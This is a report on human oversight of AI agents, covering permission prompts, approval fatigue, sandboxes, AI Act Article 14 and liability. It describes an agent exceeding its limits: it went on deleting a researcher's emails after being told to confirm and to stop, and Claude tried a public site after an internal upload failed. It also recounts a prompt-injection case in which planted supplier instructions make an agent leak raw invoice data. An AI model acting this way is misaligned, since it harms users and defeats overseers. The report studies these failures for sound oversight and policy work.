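An agent can take hundreds of steps in a session. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-step task has a 37% chance of containing no errors. Because later steps build on earlier ones, a mistake near the start can also spoil correct work that follows.

Some harm isn't visible in any single step. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor the totals only. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks for permission to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw rows instead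 of totals.

This can happen without an attacker. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a research group head whose agent handles correspondence. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it is reasonable to do so, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals go to them, and they lose supervision that the group head considers a duty.

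### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

AI agents usually seek approval beforehand through a permission prompt. The agent pauses before an action, and the user clicks to allow or refuse it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones users approved.

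Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The decline during sessions is more informative than the overall level, because the stakes were low throughout.

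When prompts are frequent, people approve them routinely, partly because refusing is rarely the right answer and reading each command delays the work. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, so it isn't a reliable sign of trust.

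Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

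Better information helps people decide which requests to approve. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. Those who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the safe ones. Those who saw the user's original instruction, the history of the file and a statement of the combined consequence approved 24% of the unsafe requests and 86% of the safe ones. The extra information made people better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, as well as more suspicious overall. Their sensitivity, the signal-detection measure of this ability, was about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for those who saw the ordinary prompt.

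Most of that gain came from giving volunteers the facts. A plain chronological log with the same information cut unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the remaining difference between the log and the combined statement could be due to chance. In the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers still approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

Careful approval also takes time. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the combined statement. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts in a session would require nearly two hours of reading, which few people would accept from a tool meant to save them work.

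Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions looks more promising. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may concern the quality of the proposed software rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists review of plans before execution among the forms of oversight that agent platforms now use. Reviewers can't tell from a plan what the agent will do after it meets planted instructions, so approving the plan does not replace checks during the task.

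### How experienced users supervise agents

People who use an agent a lot tend to move from approving its actions to watching it work. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users also went from interrupting Claude Code in 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

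Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

The data are stronger evidence that users' habits change than that the change is safe. When Claude sorted the reasons for interruptions, the largest group (32%) involved users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% involved Claude being slow, stuck or excessive. Interruptions are therefore often a routine part of working with the agent. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The study does not show how many harmful actions they stopped or missed.

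It also comes from one company and mostly from programming, where people can test the result before releasing it. A benefits agency can't test a letter to a tenant in the same way.

Agents get harder to watch as they work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. On Anthropic's wider platform, where other companies run their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

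Agents can reduce the burden of oversight by stopping to ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But like confidence thresholds, this doesn't help when the agent is confidently wrong.

An instruction to stop may also fail. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. An agent can ignore such instructions unless separate software enforces them.

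### Actions that can and cannot be undone

Review afterwards suits actions that someone can reverse. If an agent rewrites a file and the old version still exists, the user can restore it the next day. If the agent sends a message, the recipient may read it before anyone reviews it. Recovering a payment may depend on the bank or the seller. Reading confidential data doesn't alter the data, but nobody can make the agent's operator, or whoever received the data, forget it.

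Anthropic's February study classed only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible. Even at that rate, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one, if irreversible actions were spread evenly and independently. But they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as customer service, so some agents would almost never take one and others would take them often.

Undoing a step is also harder once other steps depend on it. Suppose an agent enters the wrong income for a tenant, calculates a debt from it, and emails a demand. Correcting the income does not withdraw the demand. To repair the damage, the reviewer needs a record of which later actions used the wrong figure.

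A deployer can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. If the agency holds its agent's outgoing letters until the evening, a reviewer can cancel one that afternoon. Where no delay is acceptable, approval beforehand makes more sense than review afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, so people know which prompts deserve attention.

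### Permissions, spending caps and sandboxes

Built-in limits for agents are mostly permissions that restrict which tools and data an agent can use. An agent might be able to read a customer database but not change it, or draft emails but not send them. Software outside the AI model has to enforce these limits by checking each request before passing it on.

A spending cap is easy to enforce, but it has to cover the whole sequence of purchases. With a limit of $50 per purchase, an agent could still spend $900 by making 20 purchases of $45. A cap on total daily spending would prevent this.

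An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a closed-off copy of all or part of a computer, where the agent can work without affecting anything outside. If it deletes every file there, the originals survive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. An agent also can't book a flight from inside a sealed environment, so useful agents tend to need some access to the outside.

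Agents can get around a limit without intending to, because they look for another route when the first one fails. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. A rule about where the company's data may go would have helped, unlike one about the internal drive.

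Such rules require software that can recognise consequences. Yan tested an AI classifier that sorted tools by what they do, such as spending or deleting. When a simulated user banned a category, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into which file. It detected 89% of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, it reduced one agent's unsafe effects from 43% to 5%. The monitor is probably the most direct answer to the invoice problem, though it can only follow steps that it records.

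Users can also weaken the limits. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking for approval. Some of these rules allow any Python code, which in practice allows almost everything.

### When is an agent a high-risk system?

Most of this evidence comes from coding assistants, which the AI Act will usually not treat as high-risk. The Act classifies agents as it does other AI systems, by their intended purpose or use in a regulated product, not by how much they can do by themselves.

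General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the same agent can book a restaurant and rank applicants. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat such an agent as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

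A company that gives a general agent a high-risk purpose becomes its provider in law. The original provider must then help the company comply, unless it had clearly specified that the agent should not be given such a purpose. An employer that sets up an ordinary office agent to screen CVs could therefore acquire a provider's duties, including those in Article 14, without writing any software.

### Does Article 14 assume too much control?

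Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) assumes people can understand an agent's behaviour as it happens and that stopping or reversing it is technically feasible. In their view, this form of control is hard to establish for agents.

They give several reasons for doubt. Agents can work at a speed and scale that people can't match, particularly when several interact, and people have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions. Someone has to anticipate the events that should trigger a kill switch, which is difficult in unfamiliar situations. A rollback requires a safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action. Close supervision would also remove much of the reason for using an agent.

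The point about kill switches applies mainly to automatic ones. A person can press a stop button for a reason nobody listed in advance, as Claude Code users do when they interrupt. The point about irreversible actions is stronger, since stopping an agent can't recall a message it has already sent. But that doesn't make the law unworkable. A provider that can't make an agent controllable could remove its ability to send messages or make payments, or not sell it for high-risk uses. Article 14 would then be working as intended, though the agent would be less useful.

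Baum and colleagues accept that stepping in during or after an agent's work has limits, and propose that people also oversee the agent in advance. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh in unclear cases, and when it must hand over to a human. Afterwards, the person reads the record of the agent's actions and revises the agenda.

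The head of the research group might write that supervising students takes priority over talking to journalists, and that the agent must ask before forwarding unpublished work. At the end of the week, the head could check a list of refusals to see whether students were still losing out. Baum and colleagues argue that this fits Article 14(4) because readable records help the overseer monitor the system, and an agenda expressed as reasons helps the overseer interpret its output. In their view, tripwires, handovers and the ability to revise the agenda help the overseer override or stop the system.

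Review afterwards works best for harms that are gradual and repairable. The head of the group can offer the students new meetings next week but can't retrieve a manuscript the agent has already forwarded. Reviewing records afterwards also doesn't meet the requirement for a stop function, so the agent still needs one. Baum and colleagues present advance oversight as an addition to intervention.

Yan's experiment offers some evidence on whether people can set useful rules beforehand. In it, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved every action individually. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting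 things and reading private data.

The group with advance rules did worse, blocking about 40% of the excessive actions compared with 60% for the group that was asked to approve each action. This was mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent those decisions back to them during the day. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The system blocked every excessive action covered by a "never" rule.

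This result is a warning about advance oversight but not a full test of it. The categories were broad, and participants could not revise their rules after seeing the results. The researcher also decided what counted as excessive. In the advance-rules group, everyone who was asked about a call to the airport to confirm the flight approved it, perhaps because they found it helpful. A trained overseer with narrower rules might do better, but that would need to be tested.

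Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. They also say that current agents do not seem to meet their conditions, and that if a high-risk agent needs advance oversight, deployers should wait until it meets them. Like Gardhouse and colleagues, they doubt that today's agents can satisfy Article 14. The two groups differ mainly over whether better design could change that.

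### Can another AI be the overseer?

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check by default for most individual and team subscribers. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, while the human testers blocked 143. The testers blocked only six that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

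Under Article 14(1) of the AI Act, the overseers must be "natural persons", meaning human beings. A high-risk agent supervised only by another AI would not comply, however well that AI performed.

But Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to examine each action, so an AI checker can be one of the tools a human overseer uses. That person must still be able to understand what the checker lets through, overrule it and stop the agent. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after its checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, which gives a person a defined point to step in. An overseer who saw only that the checker had approved the agent's actions would have a much weaker claim to be overseeing the agent.

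An AI can't replace a human where the law requires a human to act. It can't be one of the two people who must confirm a biometric match, and a decision approved only by an AI would still be solely automated under the GDPR.

### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's government launched a framework specifically for agents on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* notes. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), comes from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale", and describes four levels of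 human involvement:

| Level | What needs approval | Closest design |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | Pre-validation |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as making a payment; the human can step in at any time | Pre-validation with live monitoring |
| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount | Design-time constraints that trigger pre-validation |
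| Agent operates, human observes | Nothing, though someone may audit the actions later | Post-hoc review |

IMDA advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access first, then require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends introducing agents gradually and auditing whether human oversight still works, partly by monitoring override rates and response times. Monitoring response times would reveal, for example, whether staff were approving payments in one second each.

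IMDA's guidance is more practical than Article 14 and covers agents that the AI Act would not class as high-risk. But it is voluntary, whereas the AI Act's requirements will be binding. Having fewer checkpoints should reduce reviewers' fatigue, although it doesn't guarantee that their decisions are informed. Sending report.csv to the auditor is irreversible and would call for approval under IMDA's approach, but the person approving it would still need to see that the file contained the raw invoices.

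## Who answers for the harm under each design?

When a human approves decisions beforehand or can shut the system down live, that person is the easiest to blame, because they had a chance to stop the harm. The deployer or the provider usually pays for the damage. With review afterwards or built-in limits, there may be no individual to blame, so the organisations have to answer for how they set up the system.

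### Explaining, facing sanctions and paying

Accountability can mean being able to explain a decision, being subject to sanctions for it, or having to compensate the victim. A different person or organisation may be accountable in each sense. In the housing example, the caseworker who signed the refusal could lose their job, the agency would owe the arrears, and only the provider might know why the software mixed up two people with the same name.

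The AI Act puts the duty to explain mainly on the deployer. Article 86 lets people ask the deployer what part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affected them, and it covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the annex. Companies, not individual overseers, pay the Act's fines for breaching the high-risk duties, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An employer, a professional body or a prosecutor can still punish an overseer.

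Compensation mostly depends on national law, under which employers generally pay for harm their staff cause at work. Automation does not remove that responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for a refund policy its chatbot had invented, according to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*.

The usual positions are these, though contracts and national law can change them:

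| Design | Who can explain | Who faces sanctions | Who compensates | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-validation | Overseer for the approval, provider for the output | Overseer and deployer | Deployer, or provider if the system was defective | What the overseer saw, the time spent and the reason given |
| Post-hoc review | Deployer, and the reviewer if there was a review | Mainly the deployer | Mainly the deployer | Original data and output, the objection, the reply and their dates |
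| Live monitoring with deactivation | Deployer and provider, from system data | Overseer and deployer | Deployer or provider | Alerts, what the display showed, and when the overseer could act and did |
| Design-time constraints | Whoever set the limits | Provider, or a deployer that changed the limits | Provider or deployer | Each version of the limits, test results, near misses and who approved changes |

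Pre-validation shows most clearly who decided, but this can be misleading because a signature identifies the overseer who approved the output, not the people who designed the system. *Explainability matters* (2025) observes that in healthcare, keeping a human user in control narrows the liability of designers and manufacturers.

Built-in limits make it hard to assign responsibility for harm because many people help set them. An engineer chooses the threshold, a manager approves it, and the deployer may change it a year later. Unless someone records each change, a court may find that no single person made the decision.

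### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers working in industry, notes in its summary of the idea that this need not be deliberate.

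Elish drew on well-known accidents and their press coverage. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, puts the safety driver in Uber's Tempe crash in the same position as the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France jet.

High volume can put office workers in that position too. In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito (2026) argues that the law keeps humans liable, that a person can examine only so much in a day, and that competition pushes AI output beyond that amount. The overseer is then responsible for outputs nobody could have checked. Naito proposes daily caps on cases and a ban on approving them in batches. These rules would have prohibited the way former Cigna doctors described signing denials. The argument is theoretical and applies only to work where errors have severe consequences and no mechanical check is possible.

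Whether someone was a moral crumple zone depends on how much control they had and whether they took more than their share of the blame. The answers differ between the Tempe and Florida cases.

### Tempe and Florida

Arizona prosecutors charged the Tempe safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had paid the victim's relatives a settlement soon after the crash. So only the driver received a criminal penalty, and the explanation of the crash came from the NTSB's investigators.

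The punishment fits Elish's pattern better than the driver's conduct does. Uber had removed other safeguards, but the driver was streaming a video, and an attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash. The driver had enough control to deserve some of the blame, but hardly all of the criminal blame.

The Florida case also began with a distracted driver. On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, the driver of a Tesla Model S bent down to look for a dropped phone while using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (100 km/h), killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026) and a summary by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025).

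On 1 August 2025 a Miami jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by defence lawyers, calls it the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

Tesla blamed the driver, who had pressed the accelerator and so overridden the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped people from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, because without that built-in limit too much depended on live monitoring. They also attacked Tesla's marketing. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only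 there for legal reasons", which would give a driver who believed it little reason to watch the road.

The verdict is not final. Judge Beth Bloom refused to set it aside in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has urged the court to throw out the whole award, according to its *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page, which listed the appeal as pending in August. The Chamber objects to a legal duty to adopt non-standard safety features. Florida's attorney general has also filed arguments, and a state bill that would have limited manufacturers' liability died in committee in March, according to Electrek.

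Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the $200 million in punitive damages has no legal basis, both because the jury found the driver primarily responsible and because Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The first reason seems weaker, because punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved, and a company can behave badly even when someone else is more to blame for the crash.

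The two outcomes differ partly because the criminal court in Arizona had one defendant and could not assign a share of the guilt to Uber, while the civil jury in Florida was able to divide the fault and did so. Elish's idea is a useful warning about where blame tends to fall, but civil courts can shift some of it back to the company.

### Does a nominal overseer shield the makers?

Ben Green objected that mandatory oversight can make a flawed system look safe. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, raises the similar question of whether oversight adds anything or mainly persuades people to trust AI. The legal scholar Tschider suggests that humans in the loop may also serve as liability shields for the people who built the system, and JOLT Digest, published by Harvard's law and technology journal, warns that the overseer could become a "liability sponge" for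 the system's defects.

The way courts judge negligence can put the blame on the wrong party. Under the Learned Hand formula, which JOLT Digest explains, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a proper check of a benefit refusal costs €5 in staff time, 1% of refusals are wrong and each wrong one does €2,000 of harm. The check prevents up to €20 of expected harm, so skipping it is negligent. But if the agency allows its caseworkers only 20 seconds per file, the agency is responsible for skipping the check, and a court that looked only at the caseworker's signature would wrongly blame the caseworker.

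Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say in approving it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out what such evidence would have to cover: whether errors are detectable, whether overseers can identify them, whether the available interventions work, and what risks human intervention creates. Requiring this evidence would make the legitimation objection much weaker, because an agency could no longer point to a caseworker's job title as a safeguard. The requirement would be hardest to apply to rare disasters, because there are few cases on which to test the oversight.

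The main reply to Green is that there are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. Someone who is about to lose an income has an interest in being heard by a human who can understand their circumstances, give reasons and answer for the result. On this view, treating people purely as data offends their dignity even if the data lead to the right answer, so a tenant may be wronged if nobody would listen to them, even when the agency is right to refuse their claim.

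This is a good argument, but it supports only some kinds of oversight. A reviewer who meets the tenant after a refusal and can reverse it has heard them, whereas a caseworker who approves the refusal from the file alone has not, however carefully they read it. The argument therefore favours letting people contest a decision afterwards over having someone approve it beforehand, unless the approval includes a hearing. It also requires deployers to prove something different, namely that reviewers consider what people tell them and can act on it. An employer who hires an overseer to take the blame disregards that person's dignity too.

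### Do heavier penalties make overseers more careful?

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a manufacturer that sells an AI tool and a user who relies on its predictions. The tool is right with probability *q*, but the user overestimates this probability as *q̃*. After a favourable prediction, the user can make an effort to find out whether a risky option is worthwhile, for example whether a patient would benefit from an aggressive treatment. If the user finds that it isn't worthwhile, they don't go ahead.

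If the prediction was false and the risky option goes ahead, it does harm *c*. The user pays a share α of that and the manufacturer pays the rest. With *v* as the chance that the risky option is worthwhile when the prediction is right, the user keeps making an effort until one more unit of it costs as much as it seems to save:

marginal cost of effort = α × (1 − *q̃*) × (1 − *v*) × *c*

For a tool of fixed accuracy, users check the output more carefully when they bear a larger share of the liability, and less carefully when they are overconfident in the tool. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time but the user believes it is wrong only 2% of the time, checking seems to prevent only a fifth as much loss as it really does.

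The exception arises because the manufacturer also chooses the tool's accuracy. A fully liable user who overestimates improvements in accuracy will overpay for them, so the manufacturer makes the tool more accurate than is worth the cost, and the user then makes less effort. Moving some liability to the manufacturer can reverse this. Suppose the user's share falls from 100% to 80%, and the manufacturer responds by reducing accuracy from 90% to 89.5%, which the user perceives as a fall from 98% to 97%. The perceived error rate rises by half, from 2% to 3%, so the liability the user expects rises by 20% (0.8 × 1.5), and so does the incentive to make an effort.

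Under those conditions, putting all the liability on the user weakens human judgment. Obidzinski and Oytana find that full user liability is best when there is no overconfidence. They also assume a single manufacturer, a fixed decision rule, and a user and manufacturer who can both pay any damages. The user in their model buys the tool and pays for harm, so the model fits a deployer or an independent doctor better than a salaried caseworker. More effort does not guarantee less harm either, because the tool is now wrong more often.

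*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models the overseer's choice more directly. A person accepts the AI's answer, without working on the problem, if:

*P*(AI is right) ≥ *P*(person is right) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Here λ is the effort of doing the work, γ the reward for a correct result and β the penalty for a wrong one. For example, a person might be right 85% of the time and an AI 80%, with λ equal to 1. If the reward and penalty add up to 10, the threshold is 75% and the person defers to the AI. If they add up to 40, the threshold is 82.5% and the person does the work. But if the AI is right 90% of the time, no penalty is large enough to make the person do the work, because following the AI leads to fewer mistakes.

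In that model every mistake carries the same penalty, which is often not true in workplaces. *Explainability matters* argues that following the machine's recommendation can look legally safer for a clinician. Suppose the overseer would be wrong 10% of the time and the AI 20%, but a mistaken override brings three times the penalty of a mistaken approval. Approving is then safer for the overseer even though it causes twice as many errors, and doubling both penalties widens the gap. This is probably the most realistic way for heavier penalties to make oversight worse.

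Penalties also have to grow as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that, under some payment schemes, the cost of keeping people checking rises rapidly with the AI's accuracy. In a simple case, a check catches any error and takes effort the reviewer values at €1. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a penalty of €10 per missed error makes checking worthwhile. If 0.1% are wrong, the penalty has to be €1,000, which few employers could deduct from a caseworker's pay. Planting errors would help by giving the reviewer more to find.

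De Chiara, Manna and Singh use a model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* to find that making an AI system's operators liable can be desirable only if it gets them to monitor the system. Mao, Huang and Shen (2026) model physicians' liability in *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI* and find that the best level may first rise and then fall as AI gets more accurate, so a penalty that suits one version of a system may not suit the next.

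A penalty on the provider could also show customers that its human oversight is real. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) starts from the problem that customers cannot see a provider's ability to oversee its AI in the finished work. A provider could promise to pay if it fails, but if customers can prove only half of all failures, the promised sum has to be twice the loss to cover them on average. Courts that reduce contractual penalties to the actual loss make such a promise worthless.

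English courts can enforce more than the loss if the clause protects a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that working human oversight could be such an interest, and that courts would recognise it only where such promises distinguish good providers. Companies' expectations then become self-fulfilling. With Bauer's figures for England, if companies expect courts to enforce less than about 1.77 times the loss, the enforceable amount falls to the loss. If they expect more, it rises to four times the loss. No court has yet recognised this interest, and Bauer chose the figures from past cases and assumptions instead of estimating them. In this model, oversight suffers because penalties on companies are too low.

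### The new Product Liability Directive

EU countries must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It brings software and AI systems under no-fault liability, as ISRM's *Oversight is the job. Judgement is what makes it real* explains. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new rules cover products that go on the market after that date, so many systems already in use will stay under the old rules.

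The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a victim has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. A court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a missing or unusable stop button might therefore help a victim win.

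The most important rule for overseers is that a manufacturer cannot pay the victim less because a third party's act or omission contributed to the harm, although it may be able to recover some of the money from that party. The rule is old, but it now clearly applies to software. If a defective system injures a patient and a hospital's overseer misses the error, the provider still owes the patient full compensation. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the Florida victims all of their compensatory damages rather than a third.

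The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so the tenant who wrongly loses housing support and the applicant whom a hiring tool unfairly rejects would have to rely on other laws. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in such cases, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and Bauer reports that no replacement is planned.

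### What a log has to show

A log may show that a caseworker clicked "approve" at 10:42 without showing whether they could have known that the output was wrong. Janssen's *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can support a legal finding only if it contains both labels that connect events to the relevant legal categories and the relationship on which the finding depends. To establish that a person could have intervened, the record must show that they had the authority and enough time to do so at the moment of decision, and a list of actions shows neither, even if it is tamper-proof.

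For the housing claim, the agency would need to record which payroll entries the caseworker could open, whether the screen showed that they conflicted, how many files were waiting and whether the caseworker could override without a manager's consent. A caseworker who saw only a refusal and a risk score could not have known about the mix-up, but one who saw two full-time jobs in distant cities could have. Investigators in Tempe could answer this kind of question because they had the car's data and a video of the driver.

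Janssen presents this condition as necessary but not sufficient, since a complete record can still be false or describe an incompetent overseer. The condition is also untested. Janssen has planned an experiment in which expert panels try to answer the same questions from plain logs and from richer records, but has not reported results. Detailed records of what each overseer looked at, and for how long, are also a form of workplace surveillance and could discourage overrides, as logging did in Poland's job centres.

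Records also have to last long enough to be used in a claim. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, while the Product Liability Directive gives victims three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the harm, the defect and who was responsible. A deployer that deletes its logs after seven months may have complied with the AI Act but destroyed the evidence for a liability claim, including evidence that would have cleared its own overseer.

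Whoever designs the log can influence who gets the blame. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) shows that the best liability rule depends on which causes of harm a court can tell apart from the record, such as an AI's error and a patient's failure to follow instructions. Developers can design that record with future lawsuits in mind. For instance, a provider might attach the same warning to every output so that the log always shows that the overseer knew the system could be wrong. This would help the provider in court, but it would not help the overseer identify which outputs to doubt.

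## Which design suits which decision?

Pre-validation suits decisions that can wait and would do severe or lasting harm if wrong. Post-hoc review suits decisions that someone can still undo. Live monitoring with deactivation suits faults that spread over minutes or hours, and design-time constraints suit dangers that somebody can describe in advance. Few deployers make only one kind of decision, so most need a combination. They have to work out how much of each design is worth using.

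### Putting a price on oversight

A simple model gives the average cost of one decision:

cost per decision = *e*(1 − *q*)*H* + *eqh* + *rc* + *w*

- *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong
- *q* is the share of those errors that oversight catches
- *H* is the harm done by an error that nobody corrects
- *h* is the harm a person suffers before a correction arrives
- *r* is the share of decisions that someone reviews
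- *c* is the cost of one review
- *w* is the average cost of making people wait for a decision

Here *q* is the share of all errors that reviewers catch, where the total includes errors in files no reviewer opened. If reviewers open files containing a fifth of the errors and catch half of those, *q* is 10%.

Pre-validation brings *h* close to zero, but *r* is 1 and *w* can be large. Post-hoc review makes *r* small and *w* zero, but *h* can be large, and every error that nobody contests results in the full *H*. If *h* is as large as *H*, as it may be for a tenant who has already been evicted, correcting the error has no value in this model.

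The model omits correct outputs that reviewers overturn. Including them would add (1 − *e*) × *f* × *K*, where *f* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers overturn and *K* is the cost of each mistake. The model also leaves out fixed costs, such as building a stop button, and the value to a person of being heard.

### 10,000 decisions a day

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agency makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 200 are wrong. Each reviewer can spend six hours a day on cases, and an hour of a reviewer's time costs €40. An uncorrected error does €2,000 of harm, and an error corrected on appeal does €500. Waiting for approval costs the applicant €1 on average.

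If a reviewer must approve every decision and spends three minutes on each, the agency needs 83 reviewers. If they catch half the errors, which is somewhat better than experts did in the recent experiments, they stop 100 errors.

With post-hoc review, suppose 20 of the 200 wronged people contest their decisions, along with 196 people whose decisions were right. Each review takes 30 minutes because the reviewer has to consider new evidence. The agency needs 18 reviewers, who catch 80% of the 20 contested errors and correct 16.

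The agency could also combine a built-in limit with approval beforehand by setting a rule that refers the riskiest 1,000 cases to a person for approval. If those cases contain 120 of the errors, about eight reviewers spending three minutes on each case would stop 60 of those errors.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Errors stopped or corrected, of 200 | Reviewer time per error | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
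| No oversight | 0 | 0 | – | €40.00 |
| Approval of every decision | 83 | 100 | 5 hours | €23.00 |
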